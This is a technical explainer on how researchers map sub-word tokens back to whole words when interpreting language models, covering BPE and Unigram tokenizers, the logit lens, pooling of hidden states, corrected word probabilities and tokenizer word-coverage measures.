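# Mapping sub-word tokens to whole words when interpreting language models

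## Tokens, words and hidden states

Language models process text as tokens. A tokenizer, a program separate from the model, splits the text into tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. People who study language models mostly think in words, so they need ways to work out which tokens in a text make up a word, which words have their own entry in the vocabulary, and which word a model is representing at a given point in its computation.

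A vocabulary of whole words would remove the need to map tokens to words, but it could not cover all text. *Tokenization for LLMs*, a University of Washington lecture by Oh, compares the options. The Oxford English Dictionary has roughly 170,000 words, and a word-level model with all of them would still have to replace some names, numbers and misspellings with an "unknown" symbol. Single characters avoid that, but English words average about five characters, so the text becomes about five times as long, and a model's running time grows with the square of the length. Sub-word tokens are a compromise that keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces.

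### Byte-pair encoding by hand

The usual way to build a sub-word vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to machine translation. The adapted method starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols within the words of a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. The only setting is the number of merges, and the final vocabulary is the starting characters plus one new symbol per merge.

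Sennrich and colleagues printed a toy corpus with their code, small enough to work through on paper. It has four words with their frequencies, and a mark (· below) closes each word:

- l o w · (5 times)
- l o w e r · (2 times)
- n e w e s t · (6 times)
- w i d e s t · (3 times)

There are ten different letters, so with the mark the vocabulary starts at 11 symbols. In the first count three pairs tie at 9: "e s", "s t" and "t ·", each with six occurrences in "newest" and three in "widest". The runner-up is "w e" with 8. Taking the first of the tied pairs, "e s", uses up the second "e" of "newest", and "w e" drops from 8 occurrences to 2. The first five merges are these:

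| Merge | Pair joined | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

Breaking the ties differently changes the intermediate entries but still produces "est·" and "low". The vocabulary now has 16 entries, and the corpus has shrunk from 95 symbols to 54.

To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in order. For example, "lowest", which never occurs in the corpus, starts as l o w e s t ·. The first three merges combine its ending into "est·" and the last two combine its beginning into "low", which leaves two tokens, low + est·.

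At this stage "low" is still two tokens, low + ·, because no merge has attached the end mark yet. Four more merges make "newest·" and then "low·" single tokens. "Lower", which occurs only twice, is still four tokens after ten merges. Whether a word gets its own token therefore depends on how often it appears in the tokenizer's training text.

"Est·" happens to match the English superlative ending, but the procedure doesn't use grammar or meaning, and many splits in real vocabularies follow neither. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples from Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. Its tokenizer splits "patrolling" into pat and rolling, and "northeastern" into n, ort, he and astern, so neither "north" nor "east" is a piece. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example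 of "unhappiness" split into un, h and appiness, which cuts the first letter off the stem.

A single-token word is one that the tokenizer encodes as exactly one token. A multi-token word has no vocabulary entry of its own, so the tokenizer always splits it. Researchers can also split a single-token word themselves, which is called an artificial split. For example, "table" is a single token in Llama 2, but Busigin and Pinter (2026) point out in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* that the tokens "ta" and "ble" also spell it. Feeding the model those two tokens lets researchers compare the split word with its single-token form, which a multi-token word doesn't have.

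### Unigram and SentencePiece

Some tokenizers instead use the Unigram language model, which Kudo (2018) proposed in *Subword Regularization*. BPE builds its vocabulary up from characters, whereas Unigram starts with a large seed vocabulary, typically all characters plus the most frequent substrings of the training text, and shrinks it. It estimates a probability for each entry and computes how much the likelihood of the training text would fall if that entry were removed. It then keeps the entries whose removal would reduce the likelihood most (Kudo's example is the top 80%) and repeats these steps until the vocabulary is small enough. It always keeps single characters so that any word made of them can still be represented.

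Encoding differs too. Unigram has no list of merges to replay. It treats the pieces as independent, so the probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

and the tokenizer takes the split with the highest product, which a standard search procedure (the Viterbi algorithm) finds without listing every candidate. With invented numbers, if "low" has probability 0.02 and "est" 0.01, then low + est scores 0.0002. If "lowe" has probability 0.0001 and "st" 0.02, lowe + st scores 0.000002 and loses. Because every extra piece multiplies in another number below one, the method tends towards few, common pieces. It can also rank the alternatives. Kudo lists "Hello World" as Hell/o/world, H/ello/world and He/llo/world, all spelled from one vocabulary and all different sequences as far as the model is concerned. BPE returns a single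 split and no probabilities.

SentencePiece is a toolkit that can train either a BPE or a Unigram vocabulary (Kudo and Richardson, *SentencePiece*, 2018), so the term "SentencePiece tokenizer" doesn't specify the algorithm. Unigram is the default, and the multilingual translation model mBART-50 uses it, according to *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022). Llama 2's tokenizer also comes from SentencePiece but uses BPE.

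### Boundary marks, bytes and tokens longer than a word

Tokenizers mark word boundaries in different ways. Sennrich and colleagues put a mark at the end of each word, as in the toy corpus. SentencePiece replaces every space with `▁` (U+2581) and treats it like any other character, so "Hello world." may become `Hello`, `▁wor`, `ld` and `.`. The older tool subword-nmt writes `@@` at breaks inside a word. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps the space at the front of the token, and software usually displays it as `Ġ`.

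A vocabulary lists ▁table, at the start of a word, and table, in the middle of one, as separate entries with their own ID numbers. It may contain only one of them, which can confuse people looking up a word. Capitalization creates more variants. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens (▁Hawai and i) and "hawaii" into four (▁ha, w, ai and i).

Many current tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters. A byte takes one of 256 values, so the starting vocabulary has 256 entries whatever the language. In Oh's walk-through, merges receive ID numbers from 256 upwards, and the sixth merge, number 261, produces "the" with its leading space. Because the vocabulary includes all 256 bytes, it can encode any text. But the standard UTF-8 encoding uses two to four bytes for each character outside basic English text, so a token can hold a fragment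 of a character that can't be printed by itself.

A token can also be longer than a word. Standard tokenizers split the text at spaces before they count pairs, so their tokens stay inside words. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes SuperBPE, a recent variant that follows this rule until its vocabulary reaches a chosen size and then merges across spaces. Oh's examples of such tokens include "by the way" and "in the middle of". With this kind of tokenizer, mapping tokens to words requires splitting some tokens as well as joining others.

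### What happens to a token inside the model

The tokenizer outputs a list of ID numbers, and the model looks up each one in its embedding matrix, which has one row, a vector, for each vocabulary entry. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens and rows of 4,096 numbers, so its matrix holds about 131 million values. The row for "table" has no built-in relation to the rows for "ta" and "ble".

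Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Researchers also speak of the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received and passes the sum on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer in two steps, leaving out the rescaling (normalisation) that real models apply along the way:

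h_mid = h + attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a set of weights for every position over the positions it can attend to. The head computes these weights by comparing a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at each source position. It then adds up the "value" vectors from the sources in proportion to the weights and writes the result into the receiving position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) then transforms each position separately.

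The models discussed here use a mask that blocks attention to later positions. When such a model processes "northeastern" as ▁n, ort, he, astern, the hidden state at ▁n can't contain any information from the three tokens after it. Only the hidden state at the last token, astern, can combine information from all four. Researchers therefore usually look there for the result of detokenization, the process by which the model internally combines sub-word tokens into a representation of the whole word.

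Layer numbers differ between papers. Busigin and Pinter use Layer 0 for the output of the first full layer. Zhang and colleagues number that output 1 and use 0 for the embedding before it enters any layer.

A linear probe is a matrix that researchers train to predict some property from a hidden state, without changing the model. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to predict the current token and its neighbours. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, though the model may not use it.

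Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the information in an internal vector. The researcher copies the vector from one run of the model into another and measures how the result changes. For example, Busigin and Pinter took the output of one attention layer from a run on po + or and put it into a run on err + or. The late hidden state moved towards that of "poor".

### The logit lens, and why it returns tokens

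After the last layer, the model uses a second table, the output or unembedding matrix W_U, to turn the final hidden state into a prediction of the next token. This table also has one row per vocabulary entry. Multiplying the hidden state by W_U gives one score, called a logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early. It takes the hidden state h from some middle layer l and treats it as though it were the final one:

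top token = argmax over t in V of softmax( W_U · norm(h_l) )_t

V is the vocabulary and norm is the model's final normalisation. The formula above follows the usual practice of normalising the hidden state, whereas Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, print it with the normalisation around the model's input. They applied the lens to Llama 3.1 70B while it continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake. The readouts were often legible from the middle layers onward, but much less so in early layers. The English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the model produced the French ones.

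The lens can only rank vocabulary entries, because the argmax runs over V and W_U has exactly one row for each member of V. A multi-token word has no row, so it gets no score, however clearly the hidden state represents it. With the toy vocabulary of 16 entries, the lens would give 16 scores, none of them for "lowest".

Joining the highest-scoring tokens does not reliably reveal the word a hidden state represents, because the ranking doesn't show the order of the pieces or whether they belong together. Suppose a vocabulary has only three entries, with invented two-number rows: low (2, 0), est· (0, 2) and n (−1, 1). For the hidden state (1, 1), ignoring normalisation, the scores are 2, 2 and 0, and the softmax gives 47%, 47% and 6%. A model representing "lowest" could produce these numbers, but so could a model undecided between "low" and "est·" as its next token.

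W_U scores candidates for the *next* token, but a researcher studying a split word usually wants the *current* one. So Kaplan and colleagues replaced W_U with the input embedding matrix when they compared the last piece of an artificially split word, such as "ts" in ca + ts, with the single token "cats". Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for both purposes. The replacement works here because "cats" has its own row in the matrix. Multi-token words have no row in either matrix, so Kaplan and colleagues used a different technique for them.

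### Three tasks under one name

"Mapping tokens to words" can refer to any of three tasks, which need different materials and can go wrong in different ways.

- Joining strings in a text. The researcher has a list of tokens and wants the words they spell, for example to add up a score over ▁n, ort, he, astern and report it for "northeastern". This takes the tokenizer and a decision about what counts as a word, and it involves no hidden states.
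- Counting which words have their own entry. The researcher runs an external word list, the reference vocabulary, through the tokenizer and records which words come back as one token. "Northeastern" fails in Llama 2. The resulting share, the word coverage, describes the tokenizer, and a model may represent many words that its tokenizer splits.
- Finding the word that a vector represents. The researcher has a hidden state and wants a word for it. This requires the model's weights, and the answer is an inference that can be mistaken even when every string in the text is known.

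The literature uses "detokenization" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Kudo and Richardson use it to mean restoring the original text from a token sequence, which is string joining. Kaplan and colleagues, and Busigin and Pinter, use it for the process inside the model. Restoring the text perfectly is no evidence about that process.

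## Joining tokens back into words in running text

Joining and decoding the tokens from most tokenizers gives back the original text exactly. The hard part of grouping tokens into words is tracking which letters each token covers and deciding where words begin and end.

### Aligning tokens with words

The safest procedure works with character positions.

1. Save the text and the exact token sequence that went into the model. Tokenizing each word separately can give different tokens, because the space before a word usually belongs to its first token.
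2. Join the bytes of all the tokens and decode them together, because some tokens hold only part of a character.
3. Record where each token starts and ends in the text. This is a running total of token lengths. Two tokens that share a character both get that character's position.
4. Divide the text into words with a separate rule, and record where each word starts and ends.
5. Assign each token to the word whose letters it overlaps, ignoring spaces. List every token that overlaps two words.

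The sentence "I was a matron in France" comes from *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024). GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into seven tokens. Below, ␣ stands for a space, character positions start at 0, and a token's end position is the position of the first character after it.

| Token | Start–end | Word |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–1 | I |
| ␣was | 1–5 | was |
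| ␣a | 5–7 | a |
| ␣mat | 7–11 | matron |
| ron | 11–14 | matron |
| ␣in | 14–17 | in |
| ␣France | 17–24 | France |

"Matron" occupies positions 8 to 14, but the token ␣mat starts at 7 because it includes the space before the word. A rule that accepts only tokens wholly inside a word would exclude ␣mat, so step 5 accepts any token that overlaps the word.

When spaces separate the words, a shortcut works without positions. Each token with a leading space starts a new word, and every other token joins the word before it. This gives the same six words here, as long as the first token also starts a word despite having no leading space. Some tokenizers instead mark the tokens that continue a word. mBERT, a multilingual version of Google's BERT model, does this with the prefix `##`.

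Joining tokens with spaces can split a word, turning "matron" into "mat ron". Joining them without spaces restores the text but loses track of which tokens make up each word. Splitting the restored text at spaces leaves punctuation attached, so the last word of a sentence could be "France." instead of "France".

The boundary mark can also be a token by itself. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tokenized words one at a time, each with a start mark in front, for XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual model. The mark became a separate token before 87% of Chinese words and 93% of Japanese words, but only 0.8% of English ones. The shortcut would make this token the first piece of the word, while the overlap rule leaves it out because it covers no letters.

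### Deciding what counts as a word

Step 4 needs a definition of a word, and linguists don't agree on one. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example "How do you compute a word's probability?" Splitting it at spaces gives seven words, including "word's" and "probability?". Treating the question mark and the 's as separate units gives nine.

A fixed list of boundary characters can't handle characters whose role depends on context. In *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) point out that the comma is inside a word in "1,000" but marks a clause boundary in "end, he said". Similarly, the apostrophe is part of the word in "don't" but marks a possessive in "cat's". Rules based on the neighbouring characters work better. One of the paper's rules, taken from the guidelines of the Penn Treebank,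 a corpus of hand-annotated English, splits off a comma or colon only if the next character is not a digit.

Contractions can make the alignment impossible. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", whereas the Treebank guidelines split it into "do" and "n't". The token "don" overlaps both Treebank units, so no grouping of GPT-2's tokens produces them. Keeping "don't" whole is simplest for most work on hidden states.

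A hyphenated compound can usually be treated as one word or several. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, give an example in which GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "one-eyed" as ␣one, - and eyed, which a researcher can report as one word or two. "Mother-in-law" is one word grammatically but several by its sound pattern. If the results will be compared with a word list, the text should follow the list's convention. Punctuation marks may also share a token, as the full stop and closing quotation mark do in the GPT-2 example.

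Capitals should stay as they are until the alignment is finished. Lower-casing the text first changes the tokens, as with "Hawaii" and "hawaii" in Llama 2, and so gives the model a different input. Merging "World" with "world" afterwards is harmless for counting. Matching words against outside resources needs similar care, since Kiegeland and colleagues note that a popular word-frequency toolkit strips punctuation and so gives "and" and "and.," the same frequency.

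Some reading studies avoid these decisions by dropping every word with punctuation attached. This is easy, but it systematically removes words at the ends of clauses, and commas are known to affect how people read.

Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so step 4 requires a segmentation program or a hand-segmented text. The segmentation may be ambiguous, as in Kiegeland and colleagues' example 乒乓球拍卖完了. This means "the ping-pong ball auction has ended" if 拍 starts the word 拍卖 ("auction"), but "the ping-pong paddles have sold out" if 拍 ends the word 球拍 ("paddle"). A token that contained 拍卖 would fit the first reading but straddle two words in the second.

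### One vector or score per word

A split word has one hidden state for each token, but many analyses need a single vector for the whole word. The usual choices are the first token's hidden state, the last token's, or the mean over all the word's tokens. Ács and colleagues compared these and six other methods in mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, in nine languages. They trained small classifiers on hidden states from the sixth of 12 layers to predict grammatical features, parts of speech and named entities (people, places and organizations). These are some of their scores for mBERT, in per cent. The last column gives scores for a weighted mean whose weights a small network learns.

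| Task | First | Last | Mean | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
| English verb form | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Arabic noun case | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Korean parts of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| English parts of speech | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| English named entities | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 90.8 |

Finnish puts case endings at the end of the word, which probably explains why the first sub-word does badly there. The choice matters less in English, partly because mBERT splits only 14% of English words in these data, compared with 67% of Finnish ones. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three methods, and the table supports this, because a researcher who used only the first sub-word might conclude that mBERT barely represents Finnish case.

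Learned weights make scores harder to interpret. In this experiment, they raised the number of trained parameters from about 40,000 to 77,000, so part of any improvement in score may come from the pooling network rather than the model under study.

Both of these models let every position attend to the whole sentence. In models that mask later positions, the hidden state at ␣mat is the same whether the word is "mat" or "matron", and a mean over the word's sub-word positions includes that state. The last sub-word position is therefore the usual starting point.

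The hidden state at a word's last position isn't always the best one to use. *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports on Finnish-to-English translation models. In the model that read single characters, the last hidden state gave 88.2% accuracy on parts of speech, while the mean over the word's positions gave 94.8%. Information about the word was still spread over its positions. In a comparable model with BPE tokens, taking the largest value in each dimension across the sub-words did best on four of six tasks.

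The mean also gives a common suffix as much weight as an informative stem. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) raises this objection and describes two alternatives. One weights each piece by its rarity, and the other learns a query vector that sets the weights for the task.

An attribution score is a single number that estimates how much one input token contributed to an output, so the choice is between adding and averaging the scores of a word's tokens. With some methods, the scores of all tokens add up to a meaningful total, such as the change in a logit. Summing within each word preserves that total, but averaging doesn't. The choice can also change how words rank. Suppose the tokens of "northeastern" (▁n, ort, he and astern) have scores of 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the single-token word "wind" has a score of 0.3. Summing gives "northeastern" 0.4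 and ranks it above "wind", while averaging gives it 0.1 and ranks it below.

When the scores are only magnitudes with no meaningful total, summing them favours words with many tokens because the noise in each token's score adds up. Averaging is then easier to defend, and it helps to report the number of tokens beside each word's score. Positive and negative scores can also cancel, so a word with +0.4 on one token and −0.4 on another sums to zero, the same as a word that had no effect.

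Converting attention weights from tokens to words takes both summing and averaging. A head's weights from each attending token add up to one. Summing them over the pieces of the word being attended to, and averaging over the pieces of the attending word, keeps that total at one for each attending word.

### Word probabilities and the leading space

Calculating a word's probability starts with the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of its first token by that of the second given the first, and so on. For example, if a word's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.9, the word's probability is 0.0018. Researchers often report the negative logarithm, called surprisal, which turns the product into a sum: 6.64 + 2.32 + 0.15 ≈ 9.12 bits. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) computes word surprisal this way.

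In tokenizers that put the space at the front, this product is the probability that the text continues with a space and these letters, whether or not the word ends there, so it is not quite the probability of the word. In Pimentel and Meister's example, the probability of ␣mark after "She saw the" also includes "marker", "marked" and "marking".

Oh and Schuler show two consequences. "Matron" can never get a higher probability than "mat", because its probability is that of ␣mat multiplied by a number no larger than one. The probabilities of all words can also add up to more than one. If a model assigns a probability of 1 to ␣mat and then to ron, "mat" and "matron" both get a probability of 1, for a total of 2.

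The two 2024 papers arrived independently at the same correction:

P(word | context) = P(tokens | context) × B(after the word) / B(before the word)

B is the total probability that the model gives, at that point, to tokens that begin a new word, plus the probability that the text ends. In the invented example, suppose that B is 0.9 before the word and 0.95 after it. Then

0.0018 × 0.95 / 0.9 = 0.0019

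Multiplying by 0.95 removes the probability of longer words that start with the same letters. Dividing by 0.9 is necessary because the product 0.0018 includes the chance that the previous word had ended, and the researcher already knows that it had. Surprisal falls from 9.12 to 9.04 bits.

The calculation needs no extra run of the model, since the softmax at each position already gives every token's probability. The following word's probability is then divided by the same 0.95. Over a whole text these factors cancel except at the two ends, so the correction mostly moves surprisal between neighbouring words.

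Some cases need separate treatment:

- Tokenizers that mark the end of a word don't need the correction, except where they leave the mark off, typically before punctuation or at the end of a text.
- The first word of a text usually has no leading space. Its divisor is the total for tokens *without* one. The model also needs something to condition on, and *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) describes putting a special beginning-of-sequence token in front.
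- If punctuation counts as a separate unit, tokens that begin with punctuation belong in B. If they are left out, a word before a likely comma gets a much lower probability.

The space before a word must also stay with the word rather than the context. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the token `␣one` had a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the token `one` had a probability of 0.0000005.

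Correcting for the space has had modest effects on published results. Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier studies that used surprisal to predict reading times, with GPT-2 and Pythia (an open family of models). The correction slightly improved prediction on all four English datasets. The improvement was significant when they pooled the models but for only a few models individually, and the earlier conclusions still held. Oh and Schuler found that the correction worsened the fit on two of the same datasets, mainly for Pythia models early in training. They suspect that different control variables explain the disagreement. The correction is worth adopting because the numbers are not probabilities of words without it, rather than because it predicts reading times better.

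Individual words can change more. Oh and Schuler also studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation and then force them to revise it. In one such sentence, GPT-2 gave a high probability to a comma after "room", but there was none. The uncorrected method counted the improbability of the missing comma toward the next word, "turned". The correction counts it toward "room", and the estimated slowdown on the two words after "turned" became smaller.

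Later researchers questioned the approach. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (Giulianelli et al., 2024) proposes converting the token model into a character model, which can score any stretch of text. Kiegeland and colleagues object that the leading-space formalism treats "Hale" as different units in "Hale cited Levy" and "Levy cited Hale", because only the second "Hale" includes a leading space. They convert the model's probabilities to whatever units the researcher chooses, including contractions split as "do" + "n't".

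They tested this with GPT-2 Small on eye movements from 46 people reading 12 English texts. Surprisal helped predict the total time spent on a word however they defined words. For the first look at a word, it helped when they counted the space as part of the preceding word, as in the correction, but not when they counted it as part of the following one.

*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that adding word-boundary information changes the quantity researchers measure, and that character-level probabilities are too slow for most analyses. The first objection is fair, and a study should state which quantity it reports. Kiegeland and colleagues found an approximate search fast enough for typical reading datasets, though estimating word frequencies from the model took far more computation. For ordinary words with spaces between them, the simple correction takes little computation and is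 probably sufficient.

### Other tokenizations of the same word

The chain rule gives the probability of one sequence of tokens, but several sequences can spell the same word. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. With this vocabulary, the word "cab" can be split as cab, ca + b, c + ab or c + a + b. The tokenizer always produces the same split, the default, so the others never appear in ordinary training. They still get some probability, because a softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The full probability of the string is the sum over all four sequences, so the probability of the default alone is a slight underestimate.

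Adding up the probabilities of all of a text's tokenizations is rarely possible, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the text (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued for estimating the sum by sampling. Their method relied on a Unigram tokenizer, so Chirkova and colleagues developed a method that works with any tokenizer. It draws a tokenization at random, favouring those to which the model gives higher probability, and divides the model's probability for it by the probability of having drawn it. The average of this ratio over many draws (they used 30) estimates the sum.

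For GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, the bits per character under the default tokenization usually came within 0.5% of the full sum. The gap was 0.1% for French in BLOOM and 0.45% for Wikipedia in GPT-2. It reached 1.3% for Basque in BLOOM and 2% for transcribed speeches in GPT-2.

A few words are affected much more than the average. In the Wikipedia text, the default tokenization accounted for more than 99.9% of the estimated probability for 90% of the units (roughly words). For 0.7% of them, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", it accounted for less than half. Leaving out the alternatives would overstate the surprisal of such a word by more than one bit. Researchers studying rare or technical vocabulary should therefore check the effect on their own words rather than rely on the average.

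The opposite remedy is to forbid the alternative tokenizations and share their probability among the default ones. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 and Llama models in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. On Penn Treebank text, it lowered the bits per string from 201.0 to 199.1 for GPT-2 Small and by 1.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The strings average about 22 words, so the reduction is less than a tenth of a bit per word.

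The difference is large when a researcher splits a word artificially. If "table" is fed to a model as ta + ble, the product of the two token probabilities is the probability of that one unusual tokenization. It can be many times smaller than the probability of the single token, and it shouldn't be reported as the model's probability for "table".

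## Measuring how many words a tokenizer keeps whole

Word coverage, the share of a reference vocabulary that a tokenizer keeps whole, determines how many of those words the logit lens can identify. The figure depends on whether words are weighted by how often they appear. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps about 2% of one large English word list whole, but those words could make up around 70% of the words in ordinary text.

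### Four measures

Let R be the reference vocabulary, n(w) the number of tokens the tokenizer uses for word w, and f(w) the number of times w occurs in a text.

coverage by distinct words = (words in R with n(w) = 1) / (words in R)

frequency-weighted coverage = (sum of f(w) over words with n(w) = 1) / (sum of f(w) over all words)

fertility = (sum of f(w) × n(w)) / (sum of f(w))

share of entries that are words = (vocabulary entries that spell a word in R) / (all vocabulary entries)

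The last formula is the reverse of the first, because it starts from the tokenizer's vocabulary and checks it against the word list.

The toy corpus of Sennrich and colleagues is small enough to show all four. After nine merges the vocabulary has 20 entries, and the four words look like this:

| Word | Occurrences | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 5 | low· | 1 |
| lower | 2 | low, e, r, · | 4 |
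| newest | 6 | newest· | 1 |
| widest | 3 | w, i, d, est· | 4 |

Two of the four distinct words are single tokens, so coverage by distinct words is 50%. Those two account for 11 of the 16 running words, so frequency-weighted coverage is 69%. The text takes 31 tokens, so its fertility is 31/16, or 1.94 tokens per word. Three of the 20 vocabulary entries, low·, newest· and low (without the end mark), spell words on the list, so the reverse measure is 15%. It falls to 10% if an entry must include the end mark to count.

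The entry "low" also shows why a researcher should encode each word and count the tokens rather than search the vocabulary for it. A search would find "low" after the fifth merge, but the tokenizer doesn't keep the word whole until the ninth.

The share of distinct words that a tokenizer keeps whole limits how much of a dictionary can appear in a vocabulary-based readout. For a study of running text, coverage weighted by word frequency is more relevant. The reverse measure, the share of vocabulary tokens that are whole words, gives a rough idea of how many tokens in a readout will be legible as words.

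### Getting a bound from fertility

Papers report fertility far more often than frequency-weighted coverage, but one limits the other. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, point out that every split word has at least two tokens, so it adds at least one to the token count. The share of running words that the tokenizer splits is therefore at most the fertility minus one:

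frequency-weighted coverage ≥ 2 − fertility

A BPE tokenizer trained for Hausa, a West African language written in Latin letters, has a fertility of 1.19 tokens per word, so it splits at most 19% of running words and keeps at least 81% whole. A BPE tokenizer for Amharic, a Semitic language of Ethiopia, has a fertility of 1.62, so only 38% of running words are guaranteed to stay whole.

The bound gets looser as split words break into more pieces. In the toy corpus, it guarantees that at least 6% of words are kept whole, while the true figure is 69%. At a fertility of 2 or more, it gives no information. It's most useful for tokenizers with a fertility close to 1.

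A related statistic is the continuation rate, the share of tokens that are not the first token of their word. Each word has exactly one first token, so

continuation rate = 1 − 1 / fertility

and the toy corpus gives 1 − 16/31, or 48%. The rate adds no information to fertility, but it's a convenient check on published numbers. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, works an example with six units and 13 tokens, and counts five continuation tokens, for a rate of 0.38. The correct count is seven, for a rate of 0.54. The same check works on the paper's main results. A 128,000-entry tokenizer with a fertility of 1.14 should have a rate of 0.12, as reported. A 2,000-entry one with a fertility of 6.3 should have a rate of 0.84, but the reported value is 0.97. The figures for the smallest vocabularies therefore need some caution.

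### Counting against a large web list

Busigin and Pinter needed a pool of single-token words for their artificial splits, and their published counts are a good worked example of coverage. They merged three public lists of English words: the 100,000 most common words in lower case, a Google list of 10,000 common words, and a table of about 333,000 words with their frequencies from a trillion-word collection of web text. After lower-casing everything and removing duplicates, they had 338,850 candidates. They ran each candidate through each model's tokenizer and kept those that became exactly one token.

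The shares below divide their counts by 338,850. The last column divides the same counts by the approximate size of each vocabulary.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary entries | Words kept whole | Share of the list | Words per 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 7,521 | 2.2% | 15 |
| Pythia | 50,000 | 8,651 | 2.6% | 17 |
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 8,933 | 2.6% | 28 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | 28,006 | 8.3% | 11 |

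The last column gives a lower limit on the share of vocabulary entries that are whole English words, because each word counts once even if it has several entries (with and without a leading space, for example). Google's Gemma 2 keeps about three times as many English words whole as Llama 2, but they make up a smaller share of its vocabulary, which also covers many other languages.

The shares are low mainly because of the list. The other two lists can have added only about 6,000 words to the much larger web table, so roughly 98% of the candidates come from web text. Besides ordinary words, web text contains names, misspellings, foreign words, abbreviations and words run together, and a list drawn from more text collects more of these. Each one counts as much as "the" in a count of distinct words. The tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed size, so even if every one of Llama 2's 32,000 entries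 were a different word on this list, they would cover only 9.4% of it.

A web list can also make the count of whole words too high, because it contains non-words. Busigin and Pinter's example words include "corpor", which is a single token in Llama 2. When they gave the model this string, it assigned 83% probability to "ate" as the next token, so it evidently treated the string as the start of "corporate". An experiment on whole words should screen out fragments like this by checking the pool against an ordinary dictionary.

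GPT-2's position in the table is surprising, since its vocabulary is over 50% larger than Llama 2's and was built largely for English. A likely reason is how the tokenizers handle leading spaces. SentencePiece by default puts a boundary mark in front of the text, so Llama 2's tokenizer encodes a bare "table" as ▁table, the same form it has in a sentence. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add a space, and many words are in its vocabulary only with a leading space, so it splits them when they are entered bare. Busigin and Pinter don't state whether they added a space. If they didn't, the table understates how many words GPT-2 and Pythia keep whole in running text.

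Two other details in the paper look wrong. The first is that BLOOM has the same count as Llama 2, 8,933. Identical counts are normal for models that share a tokenizer, and six of the 12 models have 7,521 because they all use GPT-2's. But Busigin and Pinter list separate tokenizers for BLOOM and Llama 2, and BLOOM's vocabulary is about eight times as large, so an exact match by chance is very unlikely. A copied table row or a reused word pool is a more likely explanation, and the BLOOM figure isn't reliable enough to quote without a recount.

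They also label Gemma 2's tokenizer as SentencePiece Unigram. This is probably a mistake, because Hugging Face's software loads it as BPE. The label doesn't affect the count, which depends only on how the tokenizer encodes each word, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to sample alternative splits from Unigram probabilities.

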